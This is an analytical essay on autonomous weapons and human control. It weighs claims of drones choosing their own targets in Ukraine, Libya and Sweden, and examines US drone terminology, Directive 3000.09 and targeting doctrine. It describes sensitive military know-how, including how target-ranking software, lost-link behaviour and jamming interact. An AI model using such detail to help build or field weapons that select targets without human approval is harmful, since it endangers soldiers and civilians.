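The clearest claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who told New Scientist that ten quadcopters flew to the front in 2024 with a "Terminator mode" switched on. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without anyone's approval in a test near the town of Chasiv Yar. Pilots later sent other drones to inspect the area and concluded that the victims included "a couple of soldiers,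 one truck" (Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026)).

If this happened as he described it, it passes the test more clearly than Zaporizhzhia does, because people chose a stretch of the front and software chose which men to attack there. But the claim comes from one person in the drone industry, two years after the event, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. The later flights could show that soldiers had died and a truck had burned, but on a busy front line they could not easily show which weapon was responsible, let alone what its software had selected.

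This problem will come up again because, as Small Wars Journal notes, a weapon with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. The attacks that best fit the test may therefore leave the least evidence, unless a drone fails to explode.

A more senior source, Mykhailo Fedorov, has since described other tests. In late July 2026, just after Ukraine's president dismissed him as defence minister, he said Ukraine had tried out a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio link to a pilot. He said it had been used in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but was not in mass production (Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). According to Censor.NET, he said the drones had attacked fuel stores and military equipment and had killed no civilians.

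Fedorov was in a position to know, and his statement is more credible because it fits poorly with his country's official position. But he is also an enthusiast, and he named this weapon among the projects he might work on in the private sector. The claim that no civilians died deserves more caution than the claim that the tests took place, because Ukraine had no link to the drone and would have had to find out afterwards what it had hit, in territory that Russia controls.

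Fedorov did not say how much the operators had narrowed the choice. Fuel stores don't move, so people could have selected each one from satellite images and left the drone to pick which fuel tank to hit. An attack on military vehicles, which move, would be stronger evidence that a drone chose its own target.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

For years, the standard example came from Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts wrote that armed drones or lethal autonomous weapons, such as the Kargu-2, had hunted down retreating troops and their convoys during the fighting there in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

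People have often cited this as the first time a machine chose to kill someone, but the panel did not claim that. The "or" in its wording leaves open whether ordinary drones or Kargu-2s made a given attack. Even if a weapon is programmed to attack without a link to its operators, they may not use that feature. The panel did not report what the operators had entered, what the drone had selected and what it had hit for any single Kargu-2 strike. Its report is a reason to think that a drone might have chosen its own target in an attack in 2020, but it falls well short of showing that one did.

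### A demonstration in Sweden

In January 2026, in a public Swedish demonstration called ALMA, a drone ranked the objects it had found and struck an armoured vehicle. This differs from a person marking a truck for the drone to follow, because the software compared several objects and ranked one first. A pilot was ready to take over if something went wrong, so there was a human on the loop, whereas no pilot can take over a Molniya without a radio.

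A demonstration like this is good evidence that the parts work together, but it provides little evidence of how often the software would choose wrongly in a war. If every vehicle on a prepared range is an acceptable target, the drone can't make the most serious mistake, choosing a farm truck over an armoured vehicle. Smoke, decoys, camouflage and damaged vehicles would make targets harder to rank, as would an enemy who had learned what the software looks for.

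The reserve pilot could make such tests more informative. If a drone made 1,000 choices over realistic ground and the pilot had to stop it 30 times, the developers could report an error rate, which they can't calculate from one successful strike. The rate would include only the mistakes the pilot noticed.

### How far has the practice spread?

Russia seems to have gone beyond isolated trials. In the autumn, Beskrestnov said that Ukrainian forces detected dozens of these Molniyas every day in the Zaporizhzhia sector alone, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. Even two dozen a day would be more than 700 a month, which is a lot for an experiment but far fewer than the 200,000 or more first-person-view drones that Ukraine was using each month in 2025.

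The count may be too high. He did not explain how observers can tell that a Molniya in flight is the kind that picks its own target. If they go by its radio silence, they are again relying on the missing antenna. He described the drones as able to do specific tasks "without constant communication" with an operator, which is a weaker claim than saying they choose targets.

A more general weakness is that so many of the reports about Russia rely on Beskrestnov. Different outlets carried his claims about the first Molniya without an antenna, the mass use in July, the V2U in Kharkiv and the daily numbers in the autumn, but these are all one expert's view and don't independently confirm each other. He is a specialist who has published details of the wreckage, and his early July account of the Molniya fits what Kramer's sources found later. Lee's December assessment also agrees with his. Lee wrote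 that a Russian drone brigade uses AI-equipped Molniyas against Zaporizhzhia and Gerans against Kyiv, and that some of the drones work fully autonomously while others combine software with remote control.

The claims about Kyiv are the newest and the hardest to classify. After a heavy attack on 2 December, Beskrestnov said Ukraine protects the capital with two layers of jamming, one against drones that navigate by satellite and one against drones steered by radio. Russia now has drones that need neither satellite navigation nor radio control. If jamming prevents one from seeing its target, it may keep searching until it runs out of fuel, but a different program can make it attack almost at random, according to tv3.lt's *Rusai griebėsi naujos taktikos*. Stanovych (2026) reports the same warning in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*.

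A drone that keeps searching for one particular power station is still pursuing a target that a person chose. If a drone comes down at random, neither the drone nor a person has chosen the target in any useful sense, although the people who sent it over a city with that program accepted the result. Only a drone that attacks a similar-looking building instead would have chosen its own target, and it is not clear whether these drones do that.

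Russia probably now regularly uses the limited version, in which people pick a site and software picks an object within it, in at least one part of the war. The evidence for the wider version, in which people set only an area and a type of object, is still Kokhanovskyy's story, Ukrainian tests in Crimea that may or may not have gone that far, and Beskrestnov's example of the warehouse. Cost is unlikely to keep it rare, since the computer sells for a few hundred dollars and Beskrestnov calls the Molniya Russia's cheapest drone. Lee expects Russia to try to put AI into more Gerans and cheap cruise missiles in 2027, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

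## What do official descriptions of human control leave out?

American officials usually describe armed drones by saying that a pilot flies the aircraft, a commander approves the strike, and a human is in the loop. As far as public evidence shows, these statements are mostly true of the decision to fire from a Reaper, but they leave out most of what software does before and after that decision. American policy also doesn't require a person to make the decision to fire for every weapon.

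### How drones became "remotely piloted"

The U.S. Air Force used the term "remotely piloted aircraft" before it made a public argument for it. IT Law Wiki's *Remotely piloted aircraft* quotes a 2005 Air Force document that applied the term to "large unmanned systems", such as the Predator and the Global Hawk, that flew in controlled airspace. That definition was based on size and airspace, and it still called the aircraft unmanned. The Air Force's long-term plan of May 2009 also used the word in its title, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047*.

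By December 2009 Air Force leaders had committed to the new term. Michael Donley, the civilian head of the service, told Reuters that they wanted to recognise more clearly that the systems were not unmanned: "there is a pilot, there is a sensor operator". The blog post *Name Change For UAV Drones Approved* (2009), on War News Updates, preserves his explanation. It is an early and modest official version of the claim that a person always controls these aircraft. Donley mentioned two people but did not say how they divide the work with the software.

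Christian Fighter Pilot's *UAVs by Any Other Name* quotes a Reuters report that gives two motives for the name change. The Air Force wanted the world to know that humans had "positive control over these vehicles", and it was recruiting pilots who might spend little time inside a jet. The word "pilot" mattered to the Air Force, which had based its drone training on its courses for other aircrew, while the US Army trained enlisted soldiers as operators. "Piloted" therefore describes the operator's profession as well as the task, and the word still applies when the autopilot is on.

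Later officials made the claim more strongly. General Norton Schwartz, who led the Air Force until 2012, said the aircraft were neither "dumb" nor unmanned, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Air Force Chief Leaves Legacy In The Sky* (2012). The Air Force called its next long-term plan *RPA Vector* (2014), using the abbreviation for "remotely piloted aircraft". In May 2014 General Martin Dempsey, the most senior US officer, said nobody would ever hear him use the word "drone". In SatNews' *General Dempsey—Not Drones, Nor UAS… They're Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPAs)* (2014), he complained that Americans pictured robots that made their own decisions and carried out strikes without human oversight. "It's not like that at all," he said. MilitarySpot quotes him as saying "there is a man or woman in the loop".

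The Mitchell Institute (2021), an aerospace think tank, defends the term on similar grounds. In military usage, a "drone" is a flying target, and the institute argues that the word suggests more autonomy than remotely piloted aircraft have.

The term has always fitted some aircraft better than others. CNAS's *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015) accepted it for the Predator and the Reaper, whose pilots flew with stick and rudder, but found it "murkier" for the Global Hawk, which a person directs with a keyboard and mouse. The Reaper has since become more like the Global Hawk. Its pilots no longer need to take off or land by hand, so "piloted" describes their work less exactly than it did when Donley spoke.

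Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the Air Force's work on remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that people physically flying Predators and Reapers "can't happen in the future". He wanted one pilot "on the loop", in charge of a fleet of small drones that could largely operate by themselves. A human would still decide on airstrikes.

The official vocabulary is changing again. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo describes the command's mission as building "unmanned capabilities", so the Pentagon is using the adjective Donley wanted to get rid of.

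### Does a pilot fly for the whole mission?

The Air Force makes its boldest claim of human control in *Busted, top 10 RPA myths debunked*, an article by Barclay, a member of its public affairs staff. The article lists "RPAs fly themselves" as a myth and answers that a pilot, with a sensor operator's help, flies the aircraft "for the entire duration of the flight".

The word "flies" is accurate here if it means "is responsible for", but not if it means "controls". An airline captain flies the passengers to Madrid even if the autopilot does most of the steering. But a Reaper that loses its link follows its emergency mission with nobody in control, and the crew of the Predator that vanished in 2017 were responsible for an aircraft they could neither see nor command. The part about the sensor operator also doesn't match the 2023 Reaper manual, which lets a pilot work alone for much of the flight.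 The article predates that manual, though, and the rule may have been different when she wrote it.

Barclay also points out that nearly 200 people support each round-the-clock patrol, close to RAND's count. But staff size doesn't measure automation, because most of these people can be working on maintenance, data and video while an autopilot does nearly all the flying.

Her answer to another myth, that these aircraft strike at random, holds up better. She writes that they "do not act autonomously to drop a weapon or choose a target", and nothing in the Reaper's manual or the published accident reports contradicts this. She adds that pilots observe a person for days, weeks and sometimes months before anyone acts, which describes deliberate strikes but not dynamic ones.

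### What Directive 3000.09 lets software do

The Pentagon's formal policy is more precise than its public statements. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Scharre (2023) led the working group that drafted it and later annotated its replacement, the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

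The directive classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. A weapon system that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous one engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. As long as the operator makes that selection, the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if software does the following jobs.

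| Function, in the directive's words | What it could mean for a drone |
|---|---|
| "acquiring, tracking, and identifying potential targets" | Software finds a truck in the video, labels it and follows it |
| "cuing potential targets to operators" | Software puts the truck on a list for a person to consider |
| "prioritizing selected targets" | Software decides which of the chosen trucks a drone should attack first |
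| "timing of when to fire" | Software releases the weapon at the best moment |
| "terminal guidance to home in on selected targets" | Software steers the drone into the truck |

Software may identify a potential target, but only an operator can select it. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", but it sets no minimum for how long the operator must take or what evidence they must examine.

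Suppose software watches a road and marks 100 vehicles. An operator reviews the list in ten minutes and accepts 40 of them, an average of 15 seconds per accepted vehicle. Software then ranks the 40, assigns a drone to each, chooses the moment of attack and guides the drones in. This system would be semi-autonomous. It would still need testing, a legal review and a display that operators can readily understand. But the operator would have spent only ten minutes approving targets, and no person would have decided when to fire.

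One decision can also cover several vehicles. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a type of tank in general. An operator can select a formation of 20 tanks at once, and the weapons can divide the tanks among themselves.

Borderline cases are hard to classify as either semi-autonomous or autonomous. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, Russian operators reportedly chose a gas station and left the drone to find a propane tank there. Under the American wording, one could argue that the tanks at one named station are a specific target group, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. A drone ordered to hit the first truck on a road would be autonomous, because the operator chose only a kind of object to hit.

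The classification can also depend on how people use a weapon. Some "fire and forget" missiles start looking for a target only after launch. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the chosen targets in front of it. A missile fired at a lone warship in open water would easily meet that condition, but the same missile with the same software might not if it were fired into a crowded strait.

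### Does "appropriate levels of human judgment" mean a person in the loop?

The directive's best-known requirement is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The text doesn't require a person to approve each attack, although it sounds as if it does.

The directive's requirement for appropriate judgement does not mean that a person must approve each target. It applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and an autonomous weapon is defined as one that can select and attack a target without further intervention. If the directive required approval of each target, no autonomous weapon could comply, and there would be no reason for it to set out how officials approve such weapons.

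Another passage requires three senior officials to verify, before a new autonomous weapon enters formal development, that its design allows for human judgement "in the envisioned planning and employment processes". A commander could therefore exercise that judgement when planning a mission, by deciding where to send the weapon, for how long and against what class of target. The operators of a Harpy make these decisions before launch.

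The directive does set limits on what happens next. The weapon has to complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for more input. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. That is a serious hurdle, but it has exceptions:

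- Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this senior review.
- Supervised autonomous weapons don't need it if they defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against objects such as incoming missiles.
- In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defense secretary can waive the review.

The Pentagon has been reluctant to show how its review of autonomous weapons works. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore can't tell which weapons have passed, which have failed and which went ahead under a waiver.

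### What falls outside the directive

The directive does not cover some parts of a drone operation. It excludes munitions that an operator guides manually and gives laser-guided ones as an example. That is sensible, because a Reaper's crew keep the laser on the target until the missile hits.

Excluding unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons has larger effects. An unarmed drone could find a vehicle by itself and pass the location to an armed drone, and only the armed drone would have to comply with the directive. Targeting software such as the Maven Smart System probably falls outside the directive too, at least while it runs separately from any weapon, even though it can influence which buildings appear on a target list.

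CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking detection to attack should itself count as a weapon system, and that the Pentagon should update its definition to include it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) supports a less drastic update. The CSIS proposal would close a gap, but the new boundary would be hard to draw. A map that shows drone video also influences strikes, and a rule that treated every such map as a weapon would soon become unworkable. A narrower rule could cover only software that nominates a particular target or ranks it for attack.

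The directive also binds only the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it does not cover the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone strikes.

### "Always in the loop"

In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was answering questions about the military's joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. Bloomberg had read a revised version of the doctrine, which the military had approved in April without announcing it.

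According to the doctrine's new chapter on the future, a human initiates actions at present, but later there could be "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The word "always" in the Pentagon's statement sounds like a promise, but the doctrine shows that military planners don't treat it as one. The two texts don't strictly contradict each other, because the Pentagon's statement was in the present tense and the doctrine also describes current practice as having a human in the loop.

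The meaning of "critical" also matters. Approving a strike is surely a critical decision, but it is less clear whether the word covers adding a building to a target list, setting the confidence score at which software raises an alert, or leaving an old database entry unchecked. In the published accounts of the Minab school strike, people made decisions throughout, but having a person in the loop doesn't help much if the mistake is in something that nobody thought of as a decision.

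The phrase "AI initiates actions" is just as vague, because the action might be sending a surveillance drone for a second look or carrying out an attack. Monitoring would also become harder as the number of actions grew. A person monitoring 30 actions an hour has two minutes for each, which falls to 12 seconds at 300 an hour.

The doctrine also warns that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix describes automation as no replacement for human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. The document calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but, according to Bloomberg, doesn't supply them. The public can't check any of this in the original because the newest public version dates from 2018.

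A dispute with the AI company Anthropic also bears on how firm the promise is. The company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the department always intended to keep a human in the loop, the clause on weapons would have restricted it little in practice. But it could also have objected on principle to a supplier deciding how it fights. The dispute shows that the Pentagon wanted to keep the option open, but not that it planned to use Anthropic's models in fully autonomous weapons.

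### Has the Pentagon rewritten its policy?

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September, 90 days later, and to review it every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The update may be late, or the Pentagon may have issued it without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), contains no instruction to publish the update.

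The memorandum gives some idea of what the president wanted. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers to deployment. It also calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Having a person on the loop would satisfy that definition without anyone having to approve each action beforehand. The memorandum's only mention of human oversight is a complaint that competitors have little regard for it.

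In a letter to Hegseth that month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from harming American troops. He also warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause an incident, which could lead other countries to restrict American bases or flights. DefenseScoop (2026), which obtained the letter, reports that he objected to the "compressed" timetable.

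### Britain and the UN talks

A global ban or treaty would raise the same question of what counts as selecting a target. Governments have held diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons since 2014. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban and described such weapons as "morally repugnant". Campaigners want a requirement of meaningful human control, a stricter standard than the American one of appropriate judgement.

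Several of the countries building such weapons have resisted a binding agreement. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic listed ten, including the United States, Britain, Russia, China and Israel, that were investing heavily in military AI and had consistently opposed negotiating one. Britain's position in 2023 was close to America's, at least on this point.

Britain may be reconsidering how much it will let software do. *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian news item from 72news.ru, mentions in one line that the Financial Times had learned Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war. A single second-hand line is weak evidence of a change in policy, and "choose" could mean either that software proposes targets for an officer to approve or that it attacks without approval. The American directive would class the first as semi-autonomous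 and the second as autonomous.

A treaty that banned only weapons fitting the American definition of "autonomous" would still allow every function in the table above. It would forbid a drone from hunting trucks along a road by itself, but software could still find the trucks, propose them as targets, choose when to fire and steer the drones, as long as an operator had accepted each truck from a list.

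### What each statement covers

The official claims look much more reliable when they are limited to the decision to attack.

| Statement | Is it true of the trigger decision? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| There is a pilot and a sensor operator (Donley, 2009) | It names the people who fire, but not how they decide | The autopilot, and flight after a lost link |
| A pilot flies for the entire duration (Barclay) | It isn't about that decision | The difference between responsibility and control |
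| The aircraft don't choose targets autonomously (Barclay) | Yes, for the Reaper | Who or what proposed the target |
| Weapons allow appropriate levels of human judgment (Directive 3000.09) | Not necessarily, since the judgement can come before launch | How much judgement, and when |
| A human is always in the loop for critical decisions (Pentagon, 2026) | Probably, for current American drone strikes | Which decisions are critical, and how long the person has |

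The last row includes "probably" because little public information is available about newer weapons. The Pentagon hasn't disclosed whether anyone was controlling its LUCAS drones when they hit targets in Iran. If they flew to fixed coordinates, people had chosen the targets before launch, which would be consistent with the statement.

### Is it fair to criticise these statements?

Officials have a good case for leaving out details such as autopilot modes. Dempsey was answering people who feared that robots were killing without anyone being responsible. The relevant fact for them is that a person approves the strike and can be punished for approving it wrongly.

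Automated flight also raises few moral questions in itself, because keeping a drone's wings level doesn't involve identifying the people below or deciding whether to attack them. Automatic landing may even prevent accidents. Flight software matters morally mainly when it affects who gets hurt, for instance when a drone carrying explosives loses its way over a city.

The Pentagon also has military reasons to keep details of how its drones work out of its public statements. An enemy that knew which shapes a detector recognised could build decoys or disguise its vehicles. If it also knew exactly what a drone does when the link fails, it could jam the link at the most useful moment.

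Critics reply that responsibility is worth less when the responsible person can't check the facts. An officer may approve a target that software found, labelled and ranked, and automation bias may make the officer slower to doubt it. The officer is still accountable afterwards, but that doesn't provide the information they lacked when approving the target, or show the public whether an error began with the officer, the software or an old database.

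Practice can also differ from official policy. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements didn't align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after it entered service. The division that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

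Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. Even so, the findings are a reason not to accept a general assurance as proof. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, but such a requirement has little effect if teams lack staff who understand it.

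The Pentagon withholds more than the need for secrecy justifies. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic asked for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. The Pentagon could publish how many autonomous weapons it had reviewed, how many it had approved and how often it had used a waiver, without naming any weapon or describing its software. Those figures would give an enemy little help in building a decoy.

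After an individual strike, officials could also state whether software had proposed the target, how long a person had examined it, and whether anyone could still have stopped the weapon in its last seconds. McKenzie gave part of such an account for the Kabul strike by publishing a minute-by-minute timeline, but it didn't include what any detector was set to detect.
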